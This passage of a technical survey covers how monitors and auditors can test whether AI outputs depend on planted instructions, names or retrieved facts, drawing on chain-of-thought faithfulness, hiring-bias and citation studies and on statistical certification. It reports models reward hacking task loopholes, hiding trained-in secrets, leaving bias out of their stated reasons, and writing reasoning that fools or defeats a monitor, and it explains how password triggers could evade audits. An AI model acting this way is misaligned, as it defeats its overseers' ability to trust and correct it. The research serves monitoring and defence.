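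The definition of acknowledgement has a larger effect. Young also tried a classifier that first searched the reasoning for telltale words and sent only unclear cases to a panel of models. It found acknowledgement in 97.3% of answers influenced by the professor, while the main judge found it in 53.9%. The tested models nearly always mentioned the professor, but the main judge often found that their reasoning did not rely on the professor's opinion. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's experiment and 39% in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

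Someone who sees only the final answer learns much less than someone who also reads the reasoning. A keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

### Cues that arrive through a tool

A planted instruction usually reaches an assistant through its memory, a web page or a document. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the route matters. They gave 15 open-weight models questions with two defensible sides, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Of the 5,100 prompts, 5,000 contained a cue to the user's preference and 100 were controls. The same cue appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result.

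When their answers matched the cue, all 15 models were more likely to state a decision to tailor the answer if the cue was in the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All the models also stated the decision more often when the cue was a plain summary of the preference than when they had to infer the preference from raw material such as emails.

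This experiment measures influence less directly than Young's. The researchers kept only cases in which the model took a stance with the cue but not without it. Between 43% and 58% of those answers matched the cue, depending on how it arrived. But each topic appeared with cues for both sides, so a model that always took its own preferred side would match the cue half the time. Some of the matches may not have been caused by the cue. If models attend less to tool results, coincidental matches would be more common there and could account for part of the gap. Measuring how often a model took the same side under opposite cues would show directly how much the cue affected its answers.

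Asking for more disclosure had mixed results. The models were told in a system prompt to attribute all relevant information to its source and explain how it shaped the answer. With this prompt, the gap in unacknowledged matches between the two routes narrowed for seven models and widened for four. For the three Qwen models, it narrowed mainly because unacknowledged matches became more common when the cue was in the user's message.

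Explicit instructions tend to leave clearer traces than incidental details. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Stickland (2026) gave seven reasoning models the same nudge either as a casual remark or as an instruction to follow it and hide that they had. In two of four kinds of task, a monitor reading the reasoning caught the casual version more than 40 percentage points less often than the instruction. A planted line such as "this company is a trusted source" could well behave more like the casual remark, because it gives no order that the reasoning might repeat.

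A developer can also train a model to deny what it is doing. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained Llama 3.3 70B to follow instructions written in Base64, a standard text encoding, and never reveal them. A monitor who suspects the encoded text can ignore the denials, delete the text and rerun the prompt. This test would not work on another of their models, which they trained to answer as though the user were of a particular gender while denying that it knew the user's gender. That assumption is in the model's weights, so deleting part of the prompt cannot remove it.

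### Names on a résumé

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave hiring models real résumés from information technology and varied the candidate's name and pronouns. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination. With a short, generic job prompt, the models treated the groups almost equally. When they added a company's name, location and a description of its culture, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points. For Mistral Small 24B, the gap between Black and White candidates grew from 2 points to 11.

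The gaps favoured Black over White candidates and women over men wherever the added context produced a bias. One possible reason was the language about diversity in Meta's description of its culture, but deleting it left the gaps at a similar size. Smaller changes to the task had larger effects. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models first had to give reasons, and returned when the prompt also asked for only the top 10% of candidates. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in that last condition.)

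A paired test holds C fixed within each pair, but the size of the effect can depend heavily on which C the auditor chose. An audit that used only the generic prompt would have passed models that discriminated when the prompt described a real employer. An auditor should therefore use the employer's actual prompt and repeat the test whenever that prompt changes.

The name is also an imperfect stand-in for race or gender. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) points out that names can also carry information about age, class and region. Karvonen and Marks tried another signal by adding membership of a college's alumni network to anonymised résumés. Models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The researchers acknowledge that a college may also signal prestige or region.

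### Reversed decisions behind a small average

The larger audit in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* found smaller gaps, and their direction changed over time. It used fictitious candidates, real job postings, and a sparse prompt with no description of the company's culture. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, called back candidates with distinctively White names 2.12 percentage points more often. Every later model tested showed either no significant racial gap or one in favour of Black candidates.

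These gaps are averages over 24,024 pairs per model. Within each pair, the two candidates had the same education, work history, age and gender. The audit also counted the pairs in which the two names received different decisions:

| Model | White minus Black callback rate, points | Only the White name called back | Only the Black name called back | Share of pairs with different decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
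| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | 953 | 443 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b | −0.16 | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | 193 | 354 | 2.3% |

GPT-oss-120b had no significant average gap, but changing the name reversed its decisions twice as often as it reversed GPT-3.5-turbo's. GPT-oss-120b called back only about 13% of candidates, so roughly 45% of its callbacks went to candidates it rejected when the name was changed. Gemma-4-31B had a significant average gap but reversed the fewest decisions of any model. Ranking GPT-oss-120b and Gemma-4-31B by average gap would therefore give the opposite order to ranking them by how often changing the name reversed a decision.

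These reversals cannot all be attributed to race. The audit set the models to always choose the most probable answer, but it ran them through hosted services and reported no repeat runs with identical inputs, so some reversals may be noise. The names in a pair also differed in more than race. Comparing two White names, or two Black names, on the same résumé would show how often changing the name reverses the decision when the implied race stays the same.

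The published intervals make it unlikely that GPT-oss-120b strongly favoured White names for some jobs and Black names for others. Each posting had four pairs of candidates. With such preferences, the reversals for any one posting would tend to go the same way, which would widen an interval that treats each posting as a unit. The reported interval extends about 0.44 points either side of the estimate, barely wider than the 0.43 given by a calculation that treats all the pairs as independent. Noise, individual names and details of particular candidates remain possible explanations for the reversals.

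For their image classifiers, Teneggi and Sulam state separate null hypotheses for a population and for a single case. In the single-case version, they hold some concepts at the levels found in one image and test whether also fixing another concept changes the distribution of the classifier's output. An applicant who wants to know why a model rejected them is also asking about a single case. A gap of −0.16 points across thousands of pairs can't show what affected that applicant's result, but repeated runs of their own file under different names could.

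### Reasons that leave out the attribute

Karvonen and Marks also read the models' explanations. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often, and changing the demographic signal changed its decision on 63 résumés. Its reasoning for those résumés never acknowledged race or gender as a factor. If it had acknowledged either one 5% of the time, the chance of finding no example in 63 would be about 4%.

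One résumé described about 20 years of mostly military and government IT work. With the name Tamika Williams on it, the model reasoned that the skills were transferable and recommended an interview. With the name Todd Baker, it criticized the outdated format and lack of experience at modern technology companies, and recommended rejection. Either explanation would look reasonable to someone who saw only that one.

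*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for such omissions. A language model reads a few applications, proposes attributes that might matter, and writes two versions of each application that differ in one of these attributes. The procedure then looks for attributes that push decisions in one direction more often than the other, but are cited in the reasoning for no more than 30% of the changed decisions. The researchers applied it to seven models, using 1,336 hiring cases, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications.

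In the hiring cases, the unacknowledged gender effects all favoured women and the racial effects all favoured Black candidates, by about 3 to 5 percentage points. The search also found that QwQ-32B preferred candidates who spoke Spanish. On the loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 points more often. Its reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of the decisions that changed. In one example, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other.

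These models sometimes did mention the attributes being tested. The researchers' tables list every attribute that had an unacknowledged effect on at least one model. Where another model showed no such effect, in 83% of cases this was because its reasoning cited the attribute too often to qualify. The wording of the test also mattered. Claude Sonnet 4's preference for women went largely unmentioned in some versions of the gender test, but in another it was mentioned often enough to exceed the 30% limit. The versions signalled gender in different ways, such as pronouns, first names or phrases like "male Director". An auditor who tries only one version may wrongly conclude that a model is open about its use of gender.

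The procedure tests an average effect, so it would miss an attribute that helps as many applicants as it hurts. The automatic rewriting also produces some unlikely applicants, such as a Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation.

### False facts in retrieved passages

Experiments on retrieved documents show that a model can make the opposite error, citing a source that its answer did not come from. Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the passage supports the claim, and faithful if the passage also influenced the claim. They use the term post-rationalisation for a citation that is correct but not faithful, as when a model answers from memory and then picks a passage that agrees.

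Abbas and colleagues tested whether models' answers depend on retrieved passages by replacing a fact, usually a date, everywhere it appeared in them. They asked six small open-weight models 800 questions each, with five passages per question. Here O is the value the model states, S is the value in the passages, and C is the question and the remaining text. The models always chose the most probable next token, so each comparison uses one output per version of the passages. If a model still states the original value after the replacement, that particular change to S did not affect O.

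The experiment shows that citations are almost no evidence of where an answer came from. The four larger models cited a passage for between 89% and 100% of their claims from memory, about the same share as for their claims from the passages. Qwen2.5-7B cited a passage for all 35 of its claims from memory. The researchers had removed the original value from every passage, so none of the cited passages contained the value it was supposed to support.

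Automatic checks did not detect when a claim came from the model's memory instead of the passages. The usual check uses a separate model to judge whether the cited passage supports the claim. Abbas and colleagues measured how often each method gives a random claim from memory a more suspicious score than a random claim from the passages, where guessing would score 50%. For Qwen2.5-7B, checking the cited passage scored 53%, which is indistinguishable from chance. In ordinary use the check would have even less evidence for separating the two kinds of claim, because the passage and the model's memory would usually agree.

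The estimated share of claims from memory depends on how far the new fact is from the original. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share was 4.6% when the date moved by 2 to 5 years, 8.2% for 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% for 120 to 200 years. A less plausible date makes the model more likely to answer from memory, so these figures describe only how it handles conflicts of different sizes.

Some answers depend on both the passages and the model's memory, so a monitor should report them separately. In 140 cases, Qwen2.5-14B's output contained the false value from the passages, the value from its memory, and an objection that the source seemed wrong. Abbas and colleagues counted these as answers from the passages, which gives the model a memory rate of 13.3%. Excluding them would raise the rate to 20%, and counting them as answers from memory would raise it to about 47%.

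An incomplete edit can also give misleading results. The first version of the experiment changed the passages but not their titles. A model could read "2016 Summer Olympics" in the title, ignore the false year in the passage, and appear to have answered from memory. Correcting this roughly halved the measured rates. A monitor who removes a planted instruction faces the same risk if a second copy remains elsewhere in the prompt or memory.

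Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models statements that contradicted what the models had memorised, such as a false capital city. Just rephrasing the question could change a model's reliance on memory by up to 80 percentage points. A provider's single rate of "answers from documents" therefore depends on its test questions as well as its model.

### Deleting passages, or asking the model

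ContextCite, published by Cohen-Wang and colleagues in 2024, repeatedly deletes random parts of the context and measures how the probability of the answer changes. It then fits a simple formula that estimates how much each part contributed. Abbas and colleagues ran it on Qwen2.5-7B with 64 random deletions per claim. It distinguished claims drawn from the model's memory from claims drawn from the passages 51% of the time, no better than guessing. Deleting one passage at a time did slightly better, at 54% to 67% depending on the model.

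ContextCite can still be useful despite these results, because it measures something different. Deletion measures how much a passage adds to the probability of an answer, which may be very little if something else is enough to produce that answer, such as another passage that repeats the fact.

The most successful methods, which compared the model's probabilities at the disputed word with and without the passages, averaged 79% across the six models. But they mostly detected whether the model already knew the fact, which doesn't establish that it used that knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without the passages for 220 of the claims, yet it followed the altered passage in 191 of these. Among claims the model already knew, the best score fell to 65%. Abbas and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is accurate enough for flagging citations.

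In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) asked four models where their answers came from. When given a document stating that Paris is the capital of France, the models answered "Paris" and named the document as their source. When the document was irrelevant, they still answered "Paris" but named their own knowledge. Changing the document after the answer did not change the reported source, which depended on information stored while the model was answering. The experiments do not show whether that information records which source the model used or only that a relevant document was present. The models may therefore have been wrong to name the document as their source, since they already knew the capital.

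### How much the model's account tells a monitor

To interpret the fact that a model does not mention an input, a monitor needs to know how often the model mentions an input that affected its answer and how often it mentions one that did not. Young measured only the first rate, because the judge read only answers that a hint had changed. The second rate may be well above zero, since a model that would have chosen the hinted answer anyway may still give the hint as a reason.

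Suppose a hint changes 300 of 1,000 answers, and the reasoning includes the hint as a reason in 70% of those 300 cases and in 20% of the other 700. When the reasoning includes the hint, the probability that it changed the answer rises from 30% to 60%. When the reasoning omits it, the probability falls to 14%. If the reasoning included the hint in only 35% of the 300 cases where it changed the answer, as with the earlier-conversation hint, an omission would lower the probability only to 26%.

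In Karvonen and Marks's experiment, the absence of gender and race from the model's reasoning was almost no evidence that the decision didn't depend on them, because the reasoning left them out in every case where the decision changed. In Abbas and colleagues' larger models, a citation was likewise almost no evidence that the answer came from the passages, since citations were about equally common whether or not it did. A monitor can rerun a random sample of its own system's cases with S changed, including cases where the model's account never mentions S, to estimate how often the account mentions S when the output depends on it and when it doesn't.

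## Certifying that an output does not depend on an input

A company may want to promise its customers that planted instructions do not affect its assistant's recommendations. Failing to detect dependence doesn't justify this promise, because a test on a small enough sample will miss almost any effect. To certify that an input does not matter, a monitor has to make dependence the null hypothesis and reject it.

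### The reversed null hypothesis

The new null hypothesis is that the dependence is at least δ (delta), a size the monitor chooses in advance. By rejecting it, the monitor certifies that the dependence is smaller than δ.

| | Test for dependence | Test for a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | O and S are conditionally independent given C | The dependence is at least δ |
| Rejection means | The monitor reports a dependence | The monitor issues a certificate |
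| Type I error | A false alarm | A false certificate |
| Low power means | Real dependences go unnoticed | Good systems fail to get a certificate |

δ has to be greater than zero. Otherwise the null hypothesis would include a model that responds to S on one prompt in a trillion. Any feasible amount of data from that model would look just like data from a model that ignores S, so a test that rarely certified the first would rarely certify the second.

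The monitor also has to specify what δ measures, such as the change in the average recommendation rate or the share of prompts on which changing S changes the output. For the sign-flip model, changing S changes the output on every prompt but does not change the average rate.

### Why logs cannot support a certificate

Suppose C is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and S is a fair coin, +1 or −1, unrelated to C. One model ignores its input and outputs +1 or −1 at random. The other outputs

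O = S × h_k(C),

where h_k(C) is +1 if the k-th binary digit of C is 0, and −1 if it is 1. The random model deserves a certificate for any δ. The digit model deserves none, because changing S always reverses its output.

Under the random model, the four combinations of S and O are equally likely at every value of C. The digit model multiplies their probabilities by

1 + s × o × h_k(c),

which is 2 if o = s × h_k(c) and 0 otherwise.

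Consider any rule for issuing certificates, applied first to a log of one record. Let φ be 1 if the rule certifies and 0 otherwise. The digit model's chance of a certificate is the random model's chance plus the average of φ × s × o × h_k(c) over the random model's records. The monitor fixed the rule in advance, while h_k switches between +1 and −1 across 2^k narrow intervals, so as k grows, the contributions from neighbouring intervals cancel and this average tends to zero.

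With n records, the factor becomes a product of n such expressions. Multiplying it out gives the term 1 and 2^n − 1 other terms. Each of the others contains h_k at least once, so it also averages out to zero as k grows. Sutherland proves a general version of this step that covers every possible rule.

A rule that certifies the random model 90% of the time therefore also certifies the digit model almost 90% of the time when k is large enough. A rule whose false certificate rate never exceeds 5% can certify the random model at most 5% of the time, which is no better than the twenty-sided die.

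If the sign depends on a single digit of C, a monitor can find that digit unless it is extremely late. A wrong digit has about a one in a billion chance of fitting 30 records, so a monitor with 30 records could search the first million digits with only a 0.1% risk of a false match. A sign that depends on many digits together is much harder to find. Suppose the range of C is divided into a billion stripes and a coin toss sets the sign for each one. Unless two records fall in the same stripe, the log looks exactly like one from the random model. With 1,000 records, the chance of a shared stripe is about 0.05%, so a rule that certifies the random model 90% of the time must certify the dependent model at least 89.95% of the time for some choice of signs. A hash with a secret key can produce signs like these, and it also works on text prompts.

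S is a fair coin throughout this argument, so the argument also covers experiments in which the monitor sets S at random but runs each prompt only once. Randomising S is enough for a valid test that detects dependence, but not to certify that S affects the output on few prompts.

A weaker, pointwise guarantee is possible. The monitor could issue a certificate when Sutherland's estimate of the dependence measure Δ, described earlier, is below δ/2. As the log grows, any given model with a dependence of δ or more would eventually fail, and any given model without dependence would eventually pass. But no log size is large enough for all models, because for any size, a late enough digit can make the rule give the wrong result.

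### Lower and upper bounds on importance

A monitor could report a range for the strength of the dependence instead of a yes-or-no answer. For some quantities, data can supply only one end of the range. *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density* (Donoho, 1988) studies such cases. For example, a sample can show that a distribution has at least two peaks, but not that it has at most two, because a third might be too small to detect.

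Zhang and Janson (2020), in *Floodgate*, found a similar asymmetry for the importance of an input when the distribution of S given C is known. They measure importance by

I² = E[(O − E[O | C])²] − E[(O − E[O | S, C])²],

which is how much the squared error of the best prediction of O falls when S is added to C. If the model is deterministic, its output is always +1 or −1, and S is a fair coin, I² is the share of prompts on which changing S reverses the output.

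For a lower bound, the auditor guesses how the output depends on S and C, usually by training a model μ on separate data. Whatever the guess,

E[Cov(O, μ | C)] / √E[Var(μ | C)] ≤ I.

If the auditor guesses badly, the bound is still valid but less informative. For the sign-flip model, suppose the auditor's guess has the right sign on 80% of applications. The left side is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, while the true I is 1. With 1,000 records, the lower confidence bound would be about 0.56. If the auditor guessed that the model always favours men, the bound would be about zero. The guarantee is approximate and improves as the log grows, but it doesn't require the output to vary smoothly with C.

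For an upper bound, the auditor can predict O from C alone and use the squared error, which cannot be smaller than I² on average. This bound is too high by at least the average noise in the output, E[Var(O | S, C)]. Zhang and Janson prove in Theorem 2.4 that no valid upper bound can avoid this excess without assumptions, such as smoothness, about how O depends on S and C. More precisely, if an upper bound is pointwise valid at level α, the limiting probability that it exceeds I² by less than this average noise is at most α. The theorem assumes that S and C have a fixed continuous distribution, which the auditor may know.

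As stated, the theorem is too strong. Some regression methods converge to the true averages for every distribution with finite variance, so an auditor could use them to estimate I² and add 0.01. For every distribution, the result would eventually be a valid upper bound that is only about 0.01 too high. The proof mistakenly compares the distributions of single records instead of those of whole logs, which can differ by up to n times as much. It also relies on outputs of unlimited size, so it does not cover yes-or-no decisions. The stripes argument avoids both problems for bounds that must hold at a given sample size. The random model has an importance of 0 and the dependent model has an importance of 1, but their logs look alike, so a bound that is valid for both must be at least 1 about 95% of the time.

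A deterministic model's output has no noise, but the auditor still has to predict it from C. If the model ignores S and the auditor predicts its output correctly 95% of the time, the squared error is 4 × 0.05 = 0.2. The auditor can then certify only that S matters on at most about 20% of prompts. The best available predictor is the model itself, run again on the same prompt with a different S.

### What paired queries can certify

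Suppose an auditor draws n prompts at random from real traffic and runs a deterministic model on each with and without the planted instruction. If the instruction matters on a share p of prompts, the chance that no pair differs is (1 − p)^n. This is 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If no pair differs, the auditor can therefore state with 95% confidence that the share is below about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the same rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

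If none of 3,000 pairs shows a change, the limit is 0.1%. For an assistant that answers a million queries a day, this allows up to 1,000 changed answers daily. Lowering the limit to one a day would take three million pairs, or six million runs.

A good system can easily fail this test. If the instruction matters on 0.05% of prompts, half the limit, there is a 78% chance that at least one of 3,000 pairs will change. A larger audit can tolerate some changes. With 30,000 pairs and up to 20 changes allowed, a system at the 0.1% limit would pass less than 4% of the time, while one at 0.05% would pass about 92% of the time.

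The rule also assumes that the auditor notices every change. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm when a medical study reports none. If an automatic comparison catches only 80% of the changes that matter, the limit rises from 0.1% to 0.125%.

Prompts built from the same template provide less information than independent ones. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* had a similar problem, because many children received the varnish several times. No child had a harmful reaction, so the data could not show how closely reactions in the same child were related. The researchers therefore calculated upper limits on the reaction rate for assumed correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1. If a test of 3,000 prompts, 30 from each of 100 templates, found no dependence on the input, the same correlations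 would give upper limits of 0.1%, about 1.5% and 3% on the rate of dependence.

### Rare prompts and adversaries

The 3/n limit applies only to the kinds of prompts in the sample. If 60 of the 3,000 prompts are in German and none of them changes, the limit for German prompts alone is about 5%. If the sample contains no German prompts, the audit gives no limit for them.

An adversary doesn't choose prompts at random. Suppose a model follows planted instructions only when the prompt contains a secret 20-character password. Random prompts would almost never contain it, so the model would pass a test that used them, and the certificate would be true for ordinary traffic. But anyone who knows the password could make the model follow the planted instructions every time.

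Gilbert and McMillan (2018), in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, studied what queries to a program can certify when a guarantee must cover every input. Differential privacy limits how much a program's output can depend on one person's record. Here S is that record and C is the rest of the database. In the strictest version, changing the record may not multiply the probability of any output by more than a fixed factor. An output that appears once in a trillion runs with the record and never without it violates this guarantee, and they prove that queries alone can't verify it.

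Without further information about the program, efficient verification is possible only if the guarantee allows failures on both rare outputs and rare inputs. Even then, the number of runs per database grows as one over the square of the allowed probability of a revealing output. Privacy researchers often want that probability to be around 10^-8, which would take about 10^16 runs. Gilbert and McMillan also show that an audit with few runs can certify only a weak guarantee. They prove that if r runs per database are enough to verify a guarantee, then any program that clearly violates it has two neighbouring databases that someone could tell apart from r outputs.

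Certifying that S never matters on any prompt would take a test of every prompt or a formal proof about the network.

### Equivalence tests and the choice of δ

When the model samples its answers, some pairs will differ even if S has no effect, so the auditor cannot require every pair to match. An equivalence test instead checks whether the difference in average rates is smaller than δ. It uses two one-sided tests, one against a difference of +δ or more and the other against a difference of −δ or less. If both reject at the 5% level, the auditor issues the certificate. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −δ and +δ.

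Suppose an assistant recommends the sponsor 30% of the time with or without the instruction. To certify a difference of less than 2 percentage points with 80% power, the auditor needs about 9,000 prompts with the instruction and 9,000 without it. Halving the margin δ quadruples both numbers.

The hiring audit described earlier, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, shows how an equivalence test can differ from an ordinary test. Gemma-4-31B had a statistically significant gap of −0.67 points, with a 90% interval of about −0.83 to −0.51 if the pairs are independent. It would pass an equivalence test with a δ of 1 point, although its decisions clearly depend on the name. Changing the name reversed 11.7% of GPT-oss-120b's decisions, yet that model had no significant gap. Its interval of about −0.53 to 0.21 would pass with a δ of 1 point but narrowly fail with a δ of 0.5.

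An auditor can bound effects that go in opposite directions on different prompts by running each prompt twice with S and twice without it, as in the earlier test that estimates the average squared effect. If S has no effect and the assistant makes the recommendation 30% of the time, 10,000 prompts would typically rule out a root-mean-square effect above about 8 percentage points. The same 40,000 runs would rule out an average effect above about 0.75 points. If the auditor can assume that S never makes a recommendation less likely, bounding the average is enough, because effects cannot cancel. That assumption is plausible for a sponsor's instruction but not for an applicant's gender.

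The auditor should set δ before seeing the results. Otherwise a company could choose a δ just outside the confidence interval and always pass. In *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a safety study of a painkiller, the researchers set their limits in advance. If none of 1,250 patients had liver problems, they would conclude that the rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 cases, so they also planned comparison groups and a limit on how much higher the rate could be with the drug.

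A sensible δ depends on the harm from each changed output and the number of outputs. Changing 0.1% of restaurant suggestions may be acceptable, but changing the same share of medical recommendations could harm many patients. The auditor should publish the interval as well as the verdict, so that a hospital with stricter requirements can apply its own δ.

### One output among many

A certificate about a population does not settle a dispute about one output. Even if an auditor has correctly certified that applicants' names affect at most 0.1% of decisions, a particular rejection may be in that 0.1%.

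People who complain are not a random sample of applicants either. Suppose the name changes 1,000 of a million decisions. If 20% of the affected applicants complain and 0.01% of the others do, about 200 complaints will come from affected applicants and 100 from the rest. The name then mattered in two-thirds of the disputed cases, even though the certificate is true.

If the model is deterministic and the company has kept the version that made the decision, rerunning the applicant's file with a different name shows whether that change alters the output. The result is exact for each name tried, so it needs no δ or confidence level.

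If the model samples its answers and nobody saved the random seed, an auditor can learn only the probability of each answer from repeated runs. Suppose an assistant recommends a sponsor in 40% of runs with the planted instruction and 35% without it, and a user who received the recommendation wants to know whether the instruction caused it. In every 100 runs, at least 5 of the 40 recommendations must be due to the instruction. All 40 could be, if none of the seeds that produce a recommendation with the instruction also produce one without it. The probability that the instruction caused this user's recommendation could therefore be anywhere from 12.5% to 100%, and more runs would not narrow that range. With the saved seed, the auditor could answer the question by running the prompt once without the instruction.

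## What access to reasoning, activations and weights adds

A monitor can sometimes read a model's reasoning, activations and weights as well as its inputs and outputs. But finding gender in the reasoning or activations doesn't show that gender affected the decision. The monitor needs a further step to connect each kind of evidence to the output.

### When reasoning text helps

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, worked out when reading a model's reasoning can help a monitor at all. Let Z be the reasoning and A an attribute of the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. They compare two ideal monitors that know the model's exact probabilities. One guesses A from the prompt alone, and the other also reads the reasoning. They prove that the second monitor's advantage in accuracy is at most

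√(2 × I(A; Z | prompt)),

where I is the mutual information in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The proof actually supports a bound half as large, because a change in one probability can't exceed the total variation distance. If the reasoning provides 0.02 nats about A, for example, reading it can improve accuracy by at most 10 percentage points.

The information that the reasoning provides about the whole output has two parts:

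I(O; Z | prompt) = I(A; Z | prompt) + I(O; Z | A, prompt).

Neither part can be negative. If the reasoning provides no information about the output, it provides none about A, so the reasoning can help only if I(O; Z | prompt) > 0. This condition isn't sufficient, because all the information may be about something else. For example, if a coding model's reasoning determines whether the program will use a loop, and a separate random draw determines whether it will cheat, the reasoning provides information about the output but none about cheating.

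This condition is necessary only for ideal monitors. If a model always chooses the most probable token, the prompt determines both the reasoning and the output, so I(O; Z | prompt) is zero. Even if the reasoning made it clear that the program would cheat, it would give an ideal monitor no new information, because the monitor could already work out the output from the prompt. A real monitor can't do that without running the model, so reading the reasoning can still help it. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out this practical advantage.

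Meeting the condition also gives little evidence about whether the output depends on S. Suppose a hiring model first writes either "strong experience" or "weak experience", then rejects the applicant if and only if it wrote "weak experience". For the same résumé, it writes "weak experience" 40% of the time if the gender field is "male" and 70% of the time if it is "female". The reasoning predicts every decision, so the mutual information is as high as it can be. But changing the field changes the rejection rate by 30 percentage points, and the reasoning never mentions gender. The measure doesn't detect this effect because it holds the whole prompt fixed, including S.

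A monitor who reruns this model should therefore change the field before the reasoning begins. If the monitor changed the field but kept the old reasoning and regenerated only the answer, the decision would stay the same. In other models, S may affect the answer directly, since the model can still read the prompt after it has finished reasoning. Comparing the two kinds of rerun shows whether S affects the answer directly or through the reasoning.

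Anwar and colleagues also assume that A is a property of the output, given the prompt. Whether gender caused a rejection is a fact about the computation, and the rejection letter doesn't record it. They say it is unclear whether their framework covers such cases.

### Experiments with reasoning monitors

Anwar and colleagues trained small models on tasks with loopholes. In a coding task, the model could earn full reward by hard-coding the answers to two visible tests, while a hidden third test checked whether the program worked. In a maths task, the checker accepted any negative number as correct. In a third task, the model had to translate theorems into the formal language Lean, but it was rewarded for any result that compiled, even a trivial statement. A monitor model with 7 billion parameters read the prompt and the reasoning and judged whether the output used the loophole.

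On the maths and Lean tasks, the monitor's accuracy fell sharply even when training did not reward evading it. The model wrote plausible reasoning with correct intermediate steps, then gave an answer that used the loophole. Adding a reward for convincing the monitor made the problem worse on all three tasks.

The researchers then added a reward based on mutual information. For each output o with reasoning z, it is

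log P(o | z, prompt) − log(average of P(o | z′, prompt)),

where the average runs over 16 pieces of reasoning z′ that the model wrote for the same prompt. The reward is high when an output fits its own reasoning much better than it fits the reasoning from other attempts. With this reward, the coding model stopped cheating, the maths model never started, and the Lean model cheated less. But since every comparison uses the same prompt, the reward gives a hiring model no incentive to mention a gender effect like the one above.

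A fourth task showed that high mutual information does not guarantee readable reasoning. A 3-billion-parameter model had to solve simple equations while making the monitor expect a wrong answer. Without the information reward, it left out steps and still solved nearly 60% of the equations, while the monitor rejected almost all of its reasoning. With the reward, one of five runs stopped fooling the monitor, and three partly succeeded, for instance by including mistakes that the model did not carry into its final answer. In the remaining run, the monitor had instructions to accept incomplete reasoning, so leaving out steps no longer worked, and the model wrote reasoning the monitor could not decode. This run had by far the highest mutual information, though the model failed at the equations.

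Mutual information can also rise because the reasoning repeats the answer. In another experiment, the researchers told GPT-OSS-120B that the grader rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of reasoning texts that contained the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 55.1%.

Anwar and colleagues attribute a real monitor's mistakes to two sources. The "information gap" measures how badly the monitor predicts the output from the reasoning, and the "elicitation error" measures how badly it would judge the output even if it knew what the output was. Reasoning that the monitor can't decode widens the information gap. The audited model's own probabilities would close that gap, because they show which outputs the reasoning makes likely. Unlike asking the model whether it cheated, using these probabilities doesn't rely on its honesty.

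### What a probe can show

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict S from a model's activations. If a probe can predict from the activations whether an applicant is a woman, they encode gender in some form. But this result can be misleading, because the probe may have memorised which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a standard check, seeing how well the probe learns random labels.

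Information can be present in a model's activations without affecting its output. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) looked for a model's estimate of how expert its conversation partner was. A probe read this estimate best at layer 8, but changing the activations there had no effect on the output. Changes began to affect the output only near layer 36. The experiment used one model and 28 base conversations, so the layer numbers may not apply to other systems.

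Information can also affect an output through activations in which a probe barely detects it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the activations for the objects influenced the model's count, although probes predicted the count poorly from them. Probes predicted it well from the objects' activations in the final layers, where those activations no longer influenced the model's count.

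A probe's weights are a poor guide to which features the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a probe for truthfulness into smaller features and disabled some of them in the model. Disabling features chosen partly by how active they were changed the model's behaviour 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as disabling the features most closely aligned with the probe. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) tested probes for people's birth years in Llama-2-7B. Earlier research had found a direction that changes the model's answer, so if a probe's direction doesn't change it, the failure is due to the probe.

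Failing to find S with a probe rules out very little, because the result applies only to the type of probe used. Suppose a model stores S as the product of two random signs. Each sign alone is independent of S, so a linear probe does no better than guessing, but a probe that multiplies the signs is always right.

Internals can still help a monitor guess what S might be. Cywiński and colleagues gave an auditing model words and features extracted from the activations of models trained to hide a secret. This consistently improved the auditing model's guesses. But their most effective methods needed no white-box access. One was to start the secret-hiding model's reply with "My secret is:" and let it continue.

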